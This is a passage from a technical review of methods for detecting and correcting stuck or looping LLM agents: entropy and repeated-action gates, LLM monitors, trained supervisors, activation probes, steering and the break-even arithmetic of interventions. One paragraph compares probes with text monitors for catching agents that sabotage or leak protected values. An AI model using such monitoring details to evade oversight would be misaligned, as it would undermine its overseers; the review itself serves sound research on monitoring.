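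The forum post suggests an entropy threshold of 0.45 for stricter use but doesn't give a unit. The MALT figures suggest the unit is bits, because they include a value of 1.459 for three tools, and the maximum for three tools is 1.58 in bits but only 1.10 in nats (natural logarithms). In bits, the entropy of a two-tool mix falls below 0.45 only when one tool takes more than nine calls in ten. A steady alternation between separate test and view tools would therefore never trigger an intervention, even though Vicentino describes wandering as this pattern.

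Low entropy doesn't always mean trouble, either. Aegis' *Tool Distribution Drift in 1,960 Tau-Bench Agent Trajectories*, a blog post from the maker of a monitoring tool, compared the first four and last four tool calls in 812 customer-service runs. Entropy fell by at least 0.3 nats (0.43 bits) in 39.8% of them. Much of this decline is ordinary work, because once an agent has found the customer and the order, it needs only a few tools to finish. The post also reports that agents either keep using a variety of tools or abruptly stop, with few cases in between. But four calls can produce only five entropy values, and no two of them differ by between 0.13 and 0.35 nats, so measuring only four calls at a time creates some of that gap.

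### How many alarms are correct

A detector that flags 5% of healthy runs sounds reliable, but healthy runs usually outnumber stuck ones. Let b be the share of runs that wander, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate among the rest. The share of alarms that are correct, called precision, is

precision = r·b / (r·b + f·(1 − b))

If 5% of runs wander, and Vicentino's 70% detection rate and 5% false-alarm rate are accurate, then the detector catches 35 of the 50 wandering runs in every 1,000. It also flags an average of 47.5 of the other 950, so 35 of 82.5 alarms are correct, a precision of about 42%. Precision would be 18% if the true false-alarm rate were at the upper end of its confidence interval, and 73% if it were at the lower end.

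The base rate matters just as much. Precision is 78% if 20% of runs wander, as in Vicentino's sample, but only 12% if 1% do. Published rates cover most of this range, so a detector whose alarms are mostly correct for one agent could raise mostly false alarms for another. In *A Research Note on Looping Dynamics in Terminal Agents*, Duan, Shieh and colleagues found loops in 26.7% of runs by one 8-billion-parameter model and 13.7% of runs by the larger Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B. In *DynSTEER* (2026), a rule for stalled progress fired on 12.8% of SWE-bench Pro tasks. In *CURA* (2026), which covers agents that operate a computer through its screen, 4 of roughly 360 runs looped until they hit the step limit.

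All of this counts one decision per run, but a live gate checks repeatedly. If it had a 5% chance of a false alarm at each of 30 independent checks, it would interrupt 79% of healthy runs at least once. Real checks overlap, so they aren't independent, but developers should still measure false alarms per run, especially if an alarm ends the run.

### The same action in the same state

Entropy doesn't capture the order of the calls or their results. Many scaffolds use rules that keep some of this information. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, describes a rule that converts each tool name and its arguments into a short code and reports a loop when the same code appears twice within a window of recent steps. This rule catches the agent that alternates between tests and views, but it can also flag a healthy agent that runs the same tests before and after an edit.

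Requiring more repetition helps, up to a point. *CURA* tried a rule that fires when a sequence of three actions recurs at least three times over more than 40 steps and at most 8 of the last 20 actions are new. The rule agreed with manual review on 12 of 15 long runs. It wrongly flagged legitimate repetitive work, such as formatting table cells one at a time, and missed agents that rotated through different wrong approaches without repeating an exact sequence. *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (2026) partly addresses these missed cases by replacing each call with a label for its function in fixing a bug and searching the labels for cycles, so two searches with different keywords would count as the same kind of step.

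A gate needs some measure of progress to distinguish repetitive but useful work from a loop. For example, rerunning tests makes sense after an edit, but usually not when the code hasn't changed. *Stop Going in Circles* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) bases its gate, LoopRoute, on this difference.

In LoopRoute, the agent normally acts through Jev, a fast model that scores a list of permitted actions in a single pass and writes no reasoning. Before each action, LoopRoute summarises the observable state, such as the agent's location, what it is carrying and the available actions. It leaves out the history and the step number because those change even in a loop. It then looks up N(k, a), the number of times the agent has already carried out action a in state k. If that number is 2 or more, LoopRoute withholds the action and hands control to a large language model (LLM). The LLM chooses two actions,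 reading the environment's response in between, and control then returns to Jev automatically. The LLM can take over again if Jev gets stuck later.

In one household task, the agent had to put a cooled tomato in the microwave. Jev put it in uncooled, then kept examining, opening and closing the microwave. When Jev was about to examine the microwave for a third time in the same state, the language model stepped in, opened the door and took the tomato out. Jev finished the task at step 34. Without the language model, Jev used up all 100 steps.

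Yu and colleagues tested LoopRoute with seven language models. The last two rows are averages over the seven:

| Who acts | Household chores | Map navigation | Cooking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev alone | 77.6% | 39.0% | 54.0% |
| Jev with repeated actions replaced by its next choice | 88.8% | 62.0% | 66.0% |
| Jev with two-action takeovers | 98.6% | 99.1% | 84.1% |
| Language model throughout | 98.8% | 99.7% | 94.3% |

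Repetition predicted failure very well for this agent. On map navigation, Jev alone solved all 36 tasks in which it never repeated itself and only 3 of the 64 in which it did. Repetition's precision as a predictor of failure was therefore 95%, though the high base rate of failure (61%) raised that figure a lot.

Stopping an agent from repeating actions does not ensure that it chooses useful ones. On map navigation, replacing repeated actions cut them from 5,462 to 42, fewer than the 282 that remained with takeovers by one of the language models, yet 38% of the tasks still failed.

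The language models could solve nearly all the tasks themselves, so their takeovers might have helped at any moment. To check, Yu and colleagues gave GLM-5.3 control at random steps, for about the same total number of actions as under LoopRoute. Success was 74% on map navigation, compared with 99% for LoopRoute, and 75% on cooking, compared with 86%. This is good evidence for the gate, but it doesn't isolate the effect of timing, because the random takeovers lasted one action and LoopRoute's lasted up to two. On household chores, random takeovers did nearly as well (96.3% and 97.8% in two versions, against 99.3%), but neither version matched LoopRoute's number of model actions.

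The exact settings are less certain. With 20 tasks per environment, intervening on the second or third attempt gave 53 successes out of 60, and waiting for the fourth gave 47. Waiting for the fourth also saved no language-model calls compared with the third, presumably because the agent's problems had grown and took more help to fix. Takeovers of one, two and three actions gave 52, 53 and 50 successes, and these results are too close to show which length is best.

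The same rule worked with five other fast models, but the interventions were not always brief. Laya, which solved no household chores or navigation tasks alone, solved 95.5% of the chores and 88.0% of the navigation tasks with takeovers. On navigation, this took 1,763 requests to the language model, slightly more than the 1,740 it needed to do the tasks by itself.

A loop detector responds only to repeated behaviour, so it can't prevent a mistake that loses the game the first time the agent makes it. In Cooking, GPT-6-Astra solved all 100 games on its own but only 83 when it shared control with Jev. All 17 losses followed an irreversible action by Jev, such as ruining an ingredient.

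A coding agent would need its own definition of state, perhaps a fingerprint of the project's files together with the latest test results. An agent that keeps rerunning passing tests would then trigger the gate on its third attempt, while one that edits between tests would not. But if every test run writes a new log file into the project, the state changes each time and the agent never triggers the gate.

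### A monitor that diagnoses the problem

Some problems don't involve repeated actions that can be counted. The same sign can also mean different things in different tasks. *Sentry* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from WebShop, a simulated online shop, where a fixed rule warned the agent whenever an action left the page unchanged. In one task, the warning rescued an agent that kept repeating a search. In another, it appeared after the agent had correctly selected product options, which also leaves the page unchanged. The agent then left the page and bought the item without those options.

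At every step, Sentry uses a language model to examine the proposed action along with the agent's last five rounds of reasoning, action and result. It never has access to the task's final score. If the environment can't execute the action, Sentry asks the agent for a corrected one. If the action is valid, Sentry checks for stalled progress and for reasoning that contradicts what the agent has observed. When it finds a problem, it writes a diagnosis with supporting evidence, retrieves up to five lessons from similar past failures, and uses them to guide the agent's next step. It then reviews up to ten further rounds. If the problem has stopped and useful work has resumed, Sentry stores the repair as a new lesson.

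With Qwen3.5-9B as both agent and monitor, the average reward on WebShop rose from 0.170 to 0.468. The share of checks passed on AppWorld, a set of tasks across simulated apps, rose from 25.6% to 38.5%. On SWE-bench Lite, an easier set of software issues, the share of tasks solved rose from 20% to 30%, a gain of only five tasks out of 50. *Wink*'s method, which also uses a language model as a monitor, reached 0.264 on WebShop and 18% on SWE-bench Lite.

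Without the check on whether the agent needs help, Sentry did worse than no intervention at all, with a reward of 0.136 on WebShop and 23.7% of checks passed on AppWorld. This is the most relevant result for gating, and it provides the ungated comparison that Zavattari and colleagues' experiments lacked, at least for text corrections.

Ji and colleagues also took 200 moments at which Sentry had offered guidance and continued each run from that point twice, once with the guidance and once without. The agent got past the immediate problem in 60.5% of cases with guidance and 33.5% without, so about a third of the flagged agents would have recovered alone. The final score was better with guidance in 74 pairs, equal in 101 and worse in 25.

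Sentry itself judged whether an agent had recovered, using the same model that ran the agent. Human annotators agreed with 81.8% of its recovery judgments and 86.0% of its decisions on whether to intervene.

Getting an agent out of a loop was harder than repairing an invalid call. Sentry resolved 92.6% of the invalid actions it detected but only 64.0% of the progress failures, and only 34.0% on SWE-bench Lite. The SWE-bench Lite rate is about the same as the unaided recovery rate in the paired test, although that test mixed all four benchmarks and included other kinds of failure. The evidence that Sentry helps is therefore least convincing for long coding runs, where a gate would be most valuable.

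### Training a supervisor to pick its moments

A search agent may have only one tool, in which case its tool-use entropy is always 0. It can also waste its search budget on queries that are all different and sensible. Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, describe an agent that found the actress it needed with its first search, then ran three more searches about the same film. They trained a second model to supervise such agents.

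The supervisor has a cheap fast path and an expensive slow path. On the fast path, it reads the goal and the record so far and answers yes or no to whether this is a moment to intervene. Because the software needs only the probabilities of those two words, this takes a single pass through the model. The result is a priority v between 0 and 1. Given a threshold τ, the chance of starting the slow path is

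p = σ(logit(v) − logit(τ))

where logit(x) = log(x / (1 − x)) and σ is its inverse. If v is 0.6 and τ is 0.9, the odds are 1.5 and 9, and p is 1.5 / (1.5 + 9), or 14%. On the slow path, the supervisor reasons about the run and writes an instruction for the agent.

To train it, Shen and colleagues saved states from the middle of earlier runs, tried several interventions from each one, and compared the final rewards with those of runs that continued undisturbed. The slow path learns to prefer interventions that raise the reward. The fast path learns to rank states by

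q = average of |reward with intervention − reward without|

Because of the absolute value, q measures how much interventions change the score, whether they raise or lower it. If the undisturbed run scores 0.5 and three interventions lead to 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, then q is 0.27, although the average benefit is zero. The gate may therefore open when a poor instruction would ruin a good run, and it relies on the slow path to write a good instruction.

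The supervisor was Qwen3-8B and the search agent was Qwen2.5-7B. Across seven sets of questions, the average F1 score, which measures how closely answers match the reference, rose from 42.70 to 49.36 with 0.93 interventions per task. Without training, the same supervisor added only 1.84 points. Because Qwen3-8B is the stronger model, some of the 6.66-point gain could come from any kind of help it gives. But when Shen and colleagues trained it to help outside the run instead, the gain was only about 3.2 points for writing a plan beforehand and about 2.2 for checking answers afterwards.

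Intervening more often increased the total gain further, to 17.11 points at the maximum, although the gain per intervention fell. This counts against the idea that corrections should be rare. When the supervisor is capable and the agent is weak, helping at every step may give the best accuracy, and the reason to use a gate would then be to reduce cost. But in a system of five cooperating agents, intervening at every handover lowered the score by 7.14 points when the supervisor was untrained and raised it by 5.34 points when it was trained.

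The trained supervisor also improved agents it was not trained on, adding 15.78 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 12.01 for Mistral-7B and 5.92 for Phi-4. An activation probe can't transfer between models this way because each model has its own activation space.

### Choosing between behaviour and activations

These designs differ from probes, and from each other, in what a developer has to supply and what they are likely to miss:

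| Gate | Access | Cost | Lead time | Use with a new agent | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-use entropy | Names of the tools called | Almost none | Short, since calls must already have narrowed | Needs a new threshold and several tools | Loops that use several tools |
| Repeated action in one state | Calls and results | Almost none | None, since the agent must repeat itself first | Needs a new definition of state | Single irreversible errors |
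| Second model reading the run | Full text of the run | Extra model calls | Can catch drift before any exact repetition | Often works unchanged | Problems absent from the text |
| Probe on activations | The model's internals | Small once trained | Can precede the action | Needs a new probe for each model | States unlike its training examples |

The extra tokens and time that a second model uses vary a lot. With Sentry, for example, total token use was 1.54 times that of the agent alone. Sentry still shortened the average SWE-bench Lite task by 32 seconds because agents spent less time stuck, but it added 46 seconds to web tasks based on recorded pages.

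*No Better Than Behavioral* directly compared activations with behaviour for detecting wandering, using the same 99 runs. It measured how quickly the activations settle down from turn to turn. Early in the run, this signal at layer 31 had an area under the curve of 0.695, almost the same as the 0.688 for entropy over the first ten calls. At a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, the activation signal caught between one and three of the 20 wandering runs. The paper's title overstates the result a little, since the confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.170 to +0.211. With so few wandering runs, either signal could be considerably better than the other. Still, developers have little reason to start with activations if a list of tool names works about as well.

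Probes are better than text monitors at catching single harmful acts. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) used a probe to predict whether an agent's next call would leak a protected value, before the model had begun writing it. Monitors that read the text did far worse, even when they could read the reasoning written for the same call. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), a probe for sabotage also caught more cases than every text monitor at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Unlike wandering, which is a pattern of behaviour, a leak can be over in one step and leave no pattern to detect.

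Duan and colleagues computed entropy from the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens of each action, which requires no access to activations. This measures how predictable the next action is to the model, whereas tool-use entropy measures how varied past calls were. Their gate uses a rank test to compare recent values with those from runs that didn't loop. The values began to diverge tens to hundreds of turns before the repetition started, which would give a far earlier warning than counting repeated calls.

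Neither kind of gate helps much when an agent's actions look normal but its fix is wrong. *Cadence* (2026) ran a coding agent with LivePlan, the monitor that matches sequences of actions against fixed rules, on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite. The agent failed 152 tasks, and no rule fired in 35 of those failures (23%). In those 35 runs, the agent edited the wrong code, wrote a faulty fix or repaired only part of the problem, all through normal sequences of calls. A rule fired in the other 117 failures, so better detection alone would not have prevented most of the 152.

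For wandering, a gate that combines the probe with the record of calls looks more promising than one that uses either alone. It would open when the probe has scored the task as done for several turns, the files haven't changed and the agent still hasn't submitted. The probe would separate a finished agent from one stuck on an unsolved bug, and the record of calls would show whether the agent has changed files or submitted. Vicentino's 40 successful runs could be used to set the waiting time, because they show how many turns normally pass between a high probe score and the call that ends the run.

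## Sending a message or changing activations once the gate fires

A gate only picks the moment to intervene. What the scaffold does next can take several forms, and a formula in *Wink* for a coding agent's next step helps to tell them apart. In simplified form, it is

next step ~ f(trajectory so far, new user message)

where f is the model. A message adds to the model's input, while activation steering changes the computation inside f. The scaffold can also delete part of the trajectory, so that the model continues from a shorter record.

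### Twenty stalled runs

*Modality Matters*, from the same series as Vicentino's study of wandering, makes the most direct comparison between a message and an activation change. It used the 20 wandering runs of Qwen3.6-27B on SWE-bench Pro. When tool-use entropy collapsed during a run, the agent received one new user message. The share of agents that then called the finish tool rose from 30% to 70% (p = 0.021). Injecting a vector into the activations at layer 11 made no significant difference (p = 0.63).

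All 20 agents had failed to finish in the original recordings, so the 30% presumably comes from running them again without help. A second attempt can go differently because models pick their tokens partly at random. If the original recordings were the only comparison, the message would seem to have helped 14 agents finish, even though about 6 would have finished anyway.

The p-values come from McNemar's test, which is meant for experiments where the same cases appear under both conditions. The test ignores runs that ended the same way with and without the message. If the message had no effect, each of the other runs would be equally likely to finish only with it or only without it, like a coin toss. The split can be reconstructed from the percentages, since 30% of 20 is 6 runs and 70% is 14. If 9 runs finished only with the message and 1 finished only without it, then

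p = 2 × (1 + 10) / 2¹⁰ = 0.021

The neighbouring splits don't fit, because 8 to 0 gives 0.008 and 10 to 2 gives 0.039. The reconstructed outcomes are:

| | Finished with the message | Didn't finish with the message |
|---|---|---|
| Finished without it | 5 | 1 |
| Didn't finish without it | 9 | 5 |

For the injection, p = 0.63 most plausibly means that only four runs changed, three in one direction and one in the other. Even if all four had changed in the same direction, p would have been 0.125.

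This doesn't establish that the message worked better than the injection, because a significant effect and a non-significant one can differ only slightly. For example, if the injection gained three runs and lost one, 8 runs would have finished with the injection and 14 with the message. A direct test between them would give p = 0.031 if no run finished only with the injection, and p = 0.070 if one did.

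A neutral message worked as well as one asking the agent to make a new plan (p = 1.0), and *Modality Matters* attributes the effect to the interruption itself. With 20 runs, a modest advantage for either message could easily have gone unnoticed. Still, the explanation is plausible for wandering, because nearly all of these agents had already produced a patch and didn't need a new idea. The message's content matters more when the agent is missing something. For example, the supervisor that Shen and colleagues built for search agents helped much more once they had trained it to write useful instructions.

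It isn't obvious why a neutral message would work at all. It may work because the agent's next call then comes right after a user's message, whereas in every earlier round of the loop it came right after a tool result. Putting the same neutral words inside a tool result would test this.

### Finishing and solving

A message could raise the finishing rate just by pushing agents to submit, even if their fixes were wrong, so *Modality Matters* also ran the benchmark's tests on the submitted code. The share of issues solved rose from about 23% to 50%, which suggests that many of the extra submissions were correct.

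This evidence is weaker than the evidence on finishing. The p-value is 0.062, and the two rates come from different sessions, so any change in the set-up between sessions could have contributed to the difference. The lower rate also doesn't seem to come from one attempt at each of the 20 tasks, since solving 4 would give 20% and solving 5 would give 25%.

### Layer 11 may have been the wrong place

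*Modality Matters* concludes that a model's activations can predict failure, but that changing the outcome requires intervening on its behaviour. Within three days, later papers in the same series weakened both claims. *No Better Than Behavioral* found that an early signal in the activations predicted wandering no better than tool-use entropy did. That result doesn't address what can change an agent's course, but *The Lever Is Late* then found an intervention inside the model that can.

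Layer 11 is only 17% of the way up a 64-layer model. When Zavattari and colleagues stopped small models from asking needless questions, the layers that worked were 55% to 81% of the way up. Layer 11 is the earliest of the five layers Vicentino recorded in these runs (11, 23, 31, 43 and 55). A vector added there passes through 53 more layers, any of which can dilute its effect. If the model hasn't yet computed whether to finish, the activations at that layer may not contain a "finish" direction to push along.

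*The Lever Is Late* used activation patching, which replaces the activations at a chosen layer with those from another run. Patching in activations from successful runs raised a wandering agent's probability of calling the finish tool by 0.13 at layer 55 and by 0.15 at layer 59. Activations from a group of runs that were even less likely to finish lowered it. Patching the middle layers had no effect, and fixing the value of a sparse-autoencoder feature that represents "done" changed the probability by only 0.001.

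The change also persisted when the model generated its next step. With activations patched in the late layers, the agent called the finish tool at 5 of 12 decision points, compared with none of the 12 without a patch and none when the donors came from the other failing group.

The patching result is enough to reject the idea that only behaviour can be changed, but patching isn't yet a method for correcting agents. The p-value of 0.031 is one-sided, and the two-sided value would be 0.0625. The patch worked reliably only when the donor run's task matched the agent's, and a developer whose agent is stuck will rarely have a successful run on a matching task to copy from. Patching in an average over successful runs produced a finish call at only 3 of 12 points, which is not significant.

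The patch also acts close to the output, so it may do little more than make the words that call the finish tool more likely. Software with access to the model's output probabilities could raise the probabilities of those words directly, without a donor. The patch's 5 of 12 can't be compared with the message's 14 of 20, because the patching result covers only the next call, while an agent that received a message had the rest of the run to finish.

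### A push that makes a robot reason

Activation changes can also work by getting the model to write something useful. Makowski, Gode and colleagues (2026), in *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on*, tested this on AwareVLN, a model that guides a robot through a building using camera images and a written instruction. The first token of each reply determines whether the model writes out its reasoning or goes straight to an action. In simulation, it reasoned in 12% of replies with the camera it was trained on, but only 3% with the real robot's lower-mounted fisheye camera.

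The researchers built a steering vector by contrasting cases where the model reasoned with cases where it acted directly, and added it only to the first token at one layer. Across 306 simulated decisions with the fisheye camera, the model reasoned 20% of the time at a dose of 0.5, 55% at 1, 90% at 2 and 100% at 4. Random vectors never raised the rate above 3%.

They then ran more than 40 trials with the real robot, starting each one without steering. A human operator watched for failures, in which the robot took a wrong route without correcting itself or got stuck in a loop, and then applied the push at a dose of 3. The success rate was 37.2% before intervention and 74.4% after, with the robot recovering from 59.3% of failures. These percentages are consistent with 43 trials, with 16 successes without help and 16 recoveries from 27 failures, but these counts are reconstructed.

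The trials had no control for the recoveries, and Makowski and colleagues report no cases in which the operator spotted a failure and let the robot try again without steering. They tested random vectors only in simulation, and measured only how often the model reasoned. The protocol also couldn't lower the success rate, because it applied steering only to failed attempts.

It's hard to guess how many of the 27 robots would have recovered without help. In the paired test of Sentry, about a third of the flagged agents recovered without guidance. At that rate, about 9 of the robots would have recovered alone, more than half of the 16 that did recover. Other agents almost never recover alone. When Yu and colleagues ran their fast model without help on map and cooking tasks, at least half of the last 20 actions were repeats in every run that failed at the step limit.

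The trials also don't show that a push works better than a message, since they didn't include a written request to reason before acting. They fit the evidence from Vitenko's replay that steering often works through the text it produces. In these trials, the push affects one token, and the reasoning that follows can change the route.

### One sentence against a vector

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested both text changes and activation changes on the same kind of decision. The agent, gpt-oss-20b, moved through a small grid drawn in text, where it had to collect a key, pass a locked door and reach a goal. Before each move it reasoned for a median of 1,480 tokens, then chose left, right, up or down. The researchers cut the reasoning short at various points, forced an immediate answer and recorded the probability of each move.

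To test text, they added a sentence at the cut. It began "Wait, I should double-check this" and ended by naming the agent's second choice as the correct move. The agent usually switched, though less often when it already strongly favoured the move it would eventually make:

| Probability of the eventual move before the sentence | Share that switched to the named move |
|---|---|
| Below 70% | 100% |
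| 70% to 85% | 92.5% |
| 85% to 95% | 90.0% |
| 95% or more | 62.5% |

A neutral sentence of similar form, which named no move, changed the choice in only 9.6% of cases.

The activation tests changed the residual stream at the last 12 tokens of reasoning (fewer if the reasoning was shorter). A simple readout of these activations predicted well how decided the agent was. But adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as adding a random direction of equal length. Replacing a small part of the activations with those from another decision never produced the intended move, while replacing the full activations at all 12 tokens did so in 20.8% of cases.

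The comparison favored the sentence because it told the agent to make a specific move that the agent was already considering. The researchers also had no steering direction known to work on this model, so they couldn't check whether their method would have detected an effective one. They claim the negative result only for the layers, directions and edits they tried.

Text is easier to use because the model processes a new sentence through all its layers and builds the corresponding cache entries itself, so nobody has to find the right layer or strength. An edit to 12 tokens leaves the cache entries for more than a thousand earlier reasoning tokens unchanged, and these may return the model to its original decision. That would explain why replacing the full state worked in some cases and adding one direction didn't, though the experiment doesn't test this explanation.

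The neutral sentence did poorly here, while the neutral message to wandering agents did as well as a request for a new plan. Several differences could explain this. A wandering agent only needs to make one obvious call and has many turns to make it. The agent in the grid had to answer immediately, and an interruption gave it no reason to prefer one of the other three moves. The neutral sentence also appeared in the agent's own reasoning, while the message came from a user.

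Instructions can fail too. In another test, Okcu and colleagues combined the prompt from one decision with reasoning from another that had led to a different move. Even with only the first tenth of that reasoning present, the agent gave the move it had led to an average probability of about 0.6 or more, and the prompt's original move less than 0.17. Adding an instruction to disregard the reasoning changed the choice in only 5.8% of cases and produced the intended move in 1.0%. If an agent's earlier text has that much influence, removing some of it may work better than telling the agent to ignore it.

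### Deleting part of the history

Hou, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Verify then Steer*, tried deletion on navigation agents that stop too early. These agents follow an instruction with several parts, such as leaving the bedroom, turning right and waiting in the doorway. A lost agent may attend to the final part of the instruction while it is still near the start. The researchers measured this with a pointer

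μ = Σ pⱼ · (j − 1) / (K − 1)

where K is the number of parts and pⱼ is the share of attention on part j, out of the attention that all the parts receive. With five parts, an agent that splits its attention equally between the last two has μ = 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.875.

When μ was at least 0.95, agents using a model called NaVIDA had closed an average of 80% of the distance to the goal in successful runs, compared with 18% in 100 failed runs. Replacing images captured off the route with plain grey ones lowered μ in over 91% of cases, so the agent had apparently been treating views of the wrong rooms as progress.

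Hou and colleagues' method, PHAR, pairs an internal gate with a change to the input. When the agent proposes to stop, a probe reads the activations from the whole run and estimates whether the run has failed. If the score is above a threshold, the software refuses the stop and deletes the earliest 40% to 100% of the image history, always keeping the current view. A learning algorithm chooses how much to delete, based on whether the probe still flags the run at the next proposed stop. Hou and colleagues set the threshold to flag about 3% of successful runs.

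They also tested the parts of the method separately, on two benchmarks with 1,839 and 11,006 routes:

| Version | Success on R2R-CE | Success on RxR-CE |
|---|---|---|
| NaVIDA alone | 61.4% | 57.4% |
| Refuse the stop, keep the history | 63.3% | 59.7% |
| Refuse the stop, delete a random share | 64.7% | 60.3% |
| Refuse the stop, delete a learned share | 67.0% | 63.2% |

The second row gives flagged agents another chance without any further help, a comparison missing from the robot trials. The extra chance alone accounts for 34% of the total gain on the first benchmark and 40% on the second. Deletion helps mostly when the amount suits the case. Deleting a random share adds only 1.4 and 0.6 points, and choosing the share well adds another 2.3 and 2.9. The extra successes also take longer routes, so a score that gives less credit for detours barely moved on the first benchmark, from 54.7 to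 54.8.

PHAR corrects agents that stop too early, whereas a wandering agent keeps going too long. Removing the old rounds of tests and views from its history might break the pattern, but if the scaffold also removed the result showing that the tests pass, the agent would have good reason to run them again. A summary can keep the test result and leave out the repetition. Duan and colleagues found that making an agent's token choices more random can break loops in a terminal, but summarising the history preserves the accuracy of strong models better.

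Deletion also takes extra computation, because when something is cut from early in the conversation, the server must recompute the cache entries for everything after the cut. Adding a message at the end avoids this.

### When a changed action is a repair

Most of these experiments measure whether an agent's behavior changed. Li and Li (2026), in *When Does Correction Become Repair?*, also recorded what each decision changed to. They studied the choice a model makes before any tool runs: call a tool, ask the user for missing information, answer directly, or decline. With four options, a model can switch from one wrong choice to another, which can't happen when there are only two.

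A probe reads the activations and predicts which kind of mistake the model is about to make, such as calling a tool when it should decline. If the probe is confident enough, the software processes the input again and adds a vector built for that mistake. On the test set for Phi-3.5-mini, the probe fired on 293 decisions:

| Before the push | After the push | Decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 107 |
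| Wrong | A different wrong action | 46 |
| Wrong | The same wrong action | 47 |
| Right | Right | 41 |
| Right | Wrong | 52 |

The push changed 205 decisions. It corrected only 107 of them (52%) and made 52 correct ones wrong, for a net gain of 55. The usual summary would report only that net gain, leaving out that the push broke more than half of the correct decisions it was applied to, even with the probe's threshold raised to a confidence of 0.9.

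The same change in behavior can be right or wrong, depending on the request. Suppose changing the activations makes a model ask the user a question instead of searching for flights. If the user forgot to name a departure city, asking is right. If the user wants something that none of the tools can do, the model should decline, and asking for a flight number replaces one error with another. If the request was complete, searching was right, and the intervention introduced an error.

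Results also varied a lot between models. On Qwen3-8B, 52 wrong decisions changed, 38 of them to the right action. No correct decision became wrong, but the probe fired on only 6 correct decisions, too few to estimate the risk of breaking them. On Mistral-7B, the designed vector had a net gain of 12, compared with 19 for the same vector reversed and an average of 29 for random vectors. Without those controls, the gain of 12 would have looked like a successful correction. Some models evidently make better choices after almost any disturbance, and the neutral message to the wandering agents may have worked in a similar way.

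Steering the activations wasn't clearly better than adjusting the output. On Qwen3-8B, Li and Li compared steering with shifting the model's final scores for the four options. Shifting the scores corrected 37 wrong decisions, almost the same as the 38 from steering. It changed 21 others to a different wrong action, compared with 14 for steering, but that difference wasn't statistically clear.

As with wandering, the best layers for reading a decision were not always the best for changing it. The probe was about equally accurate across the middle layers, while the effect of steering dropped sharply in later ones. Steering worked best before the layer where the probe read the decision, whereas in *The Lever Is Late* it changed the finish call only near the top of the model. Later layers are therefore not always better for steering, and a developer has to test several layers for each decision.

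The 107 correct choices don't show that the model completed any tasks, because Li and Li scored the four options without running a tool. A model that correctly decides to search for flights can still enter the wrong date. Similarly, an agent that submits a patch after an intervention has changed its action, but submitting is correct only if the patch is ready, and the task is complete only if the patch fixes the bug.

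The Phi-3.5-mini figures also show how accurate a gate has to be before such a push is worth using. The push fixed 53.5% of the wrong decisions it touched and broke 55.9% of the right ones. If a share e of the gate's alarms are correct, the net gain per alarm is

0.535·e − 0.559·(1 − e)

which is positive only when e is above 51%. In this experiment, 68% of the alarms were correct. A gate like the entropy detector, with 42% of its alarms correct when one run in twenty wanders, would fall short. If the push fixed and broke decisions at the same rates, every 100 alarms would leave the agent with about 10 fewer correct decisions than before.

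## When in a run an intervention helps and when it harms

The 51% threshold for Phi-3.5-mini is one case of a general rule. An intervention helps overall when it saves more runs from failure than it causes to fail. That depends on what share of the interrupted runs would have failed without it, how often it rescues those runs, and how often it ruins the others.

### The break-even rule

Let p be the share of interrupted runs that would have failed if left alone. The recovery rate r is the share of those that the intervention turns into successes. The disruption rate d is the share of the healthy runs that it turns into failures. The change in the success rate is then

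net gain = p·r − (1 − p)·d

This is positive when p·r is larger than d − p·d. Collecting the terms with p gives p·(r + d) > d, or

p > d / (r + d)

Suppose an intervention rescues 40% of the runs that would have failed (r = 0.4) and ruins 10% of those that would have succeeded (d = 0.1). It produces a net gain only if more than d / (r + d) = 0.1 / 0.5, or 20%, of the interrupted runs would have failed. If 50 of 100 interrupted runs would have failed, the intervention rescues 20 and ruins 5, for a net gain of 15. If only 10 would have failed, it rescues 4 and ruins 9, for a net loss of 5.

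For a gate, p is the precision of its alarms, which can be low when failures are rare. If the software interrupts every run, p is the failure rate.

Some interventions help even when the model would have got few answers wrong. In *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* (2026), activation steering corrected 38.7% of the GSM8K mathematics problems that Llama-3.1-8B had got wrong and caused errors on 3.3% of those it had got right. Accuracy rose from 79.3% to 84.6%. At those rates, steering raises accuracy whenever more than 8% of the answers would have been wrong without it.

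You can't calculate an intervention's threshold from its net gain alone, where the threshold is the failure rate above which the intervention helps. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that equal net gains can hide very different rates of repair and harm. Suppose 50 of 100 runs fail without help. One intervention fixes 6 of them but breaks 1 run that would have succeeded. Another fixes 30 and breaks 25, so both gain 5 runs. The thresholds are 14% for the first and 45% for the second. If a better model lowers the failure rate to 40% and the repair and harm rates stay the same, the first still gains 3.6 points, but the second loses 6.

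### An accurate critic that made agents worse

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, applied this rule to agents built on Qwen-3-8B, GLM-4.7 and MiniMax-M2.1. They trained a small language model as a critic. It reads each step and predicts whether the run will fail, with an area under the curve of 0.94 on held-out tasks. When the predicted chance of failure exceeded 60%, the software either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or kept the action and added a warning. The software could intervene up to three times per run.

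They tried both interventions with the critic's original scores and with recalibrated ones, which makes four versions. HotpotQA consists of questions that require combining facts, GAIA of research tasks for an assistant, and ALFWorld of simulated household chores:

| Benchmark | Model | Success without intervention | Success with intervention, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 49.7% to 54.7% |
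| HotpotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 66.7% to 70.3% |
| HotpotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 34.7% to 38.5% |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 8.9% to 14.5% |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 23.3% to 31.1% |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 12.2% to 16.7% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 6.9% to 8.6% |
| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 13.4% to 15.8% |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 15.3% to 16.6% |

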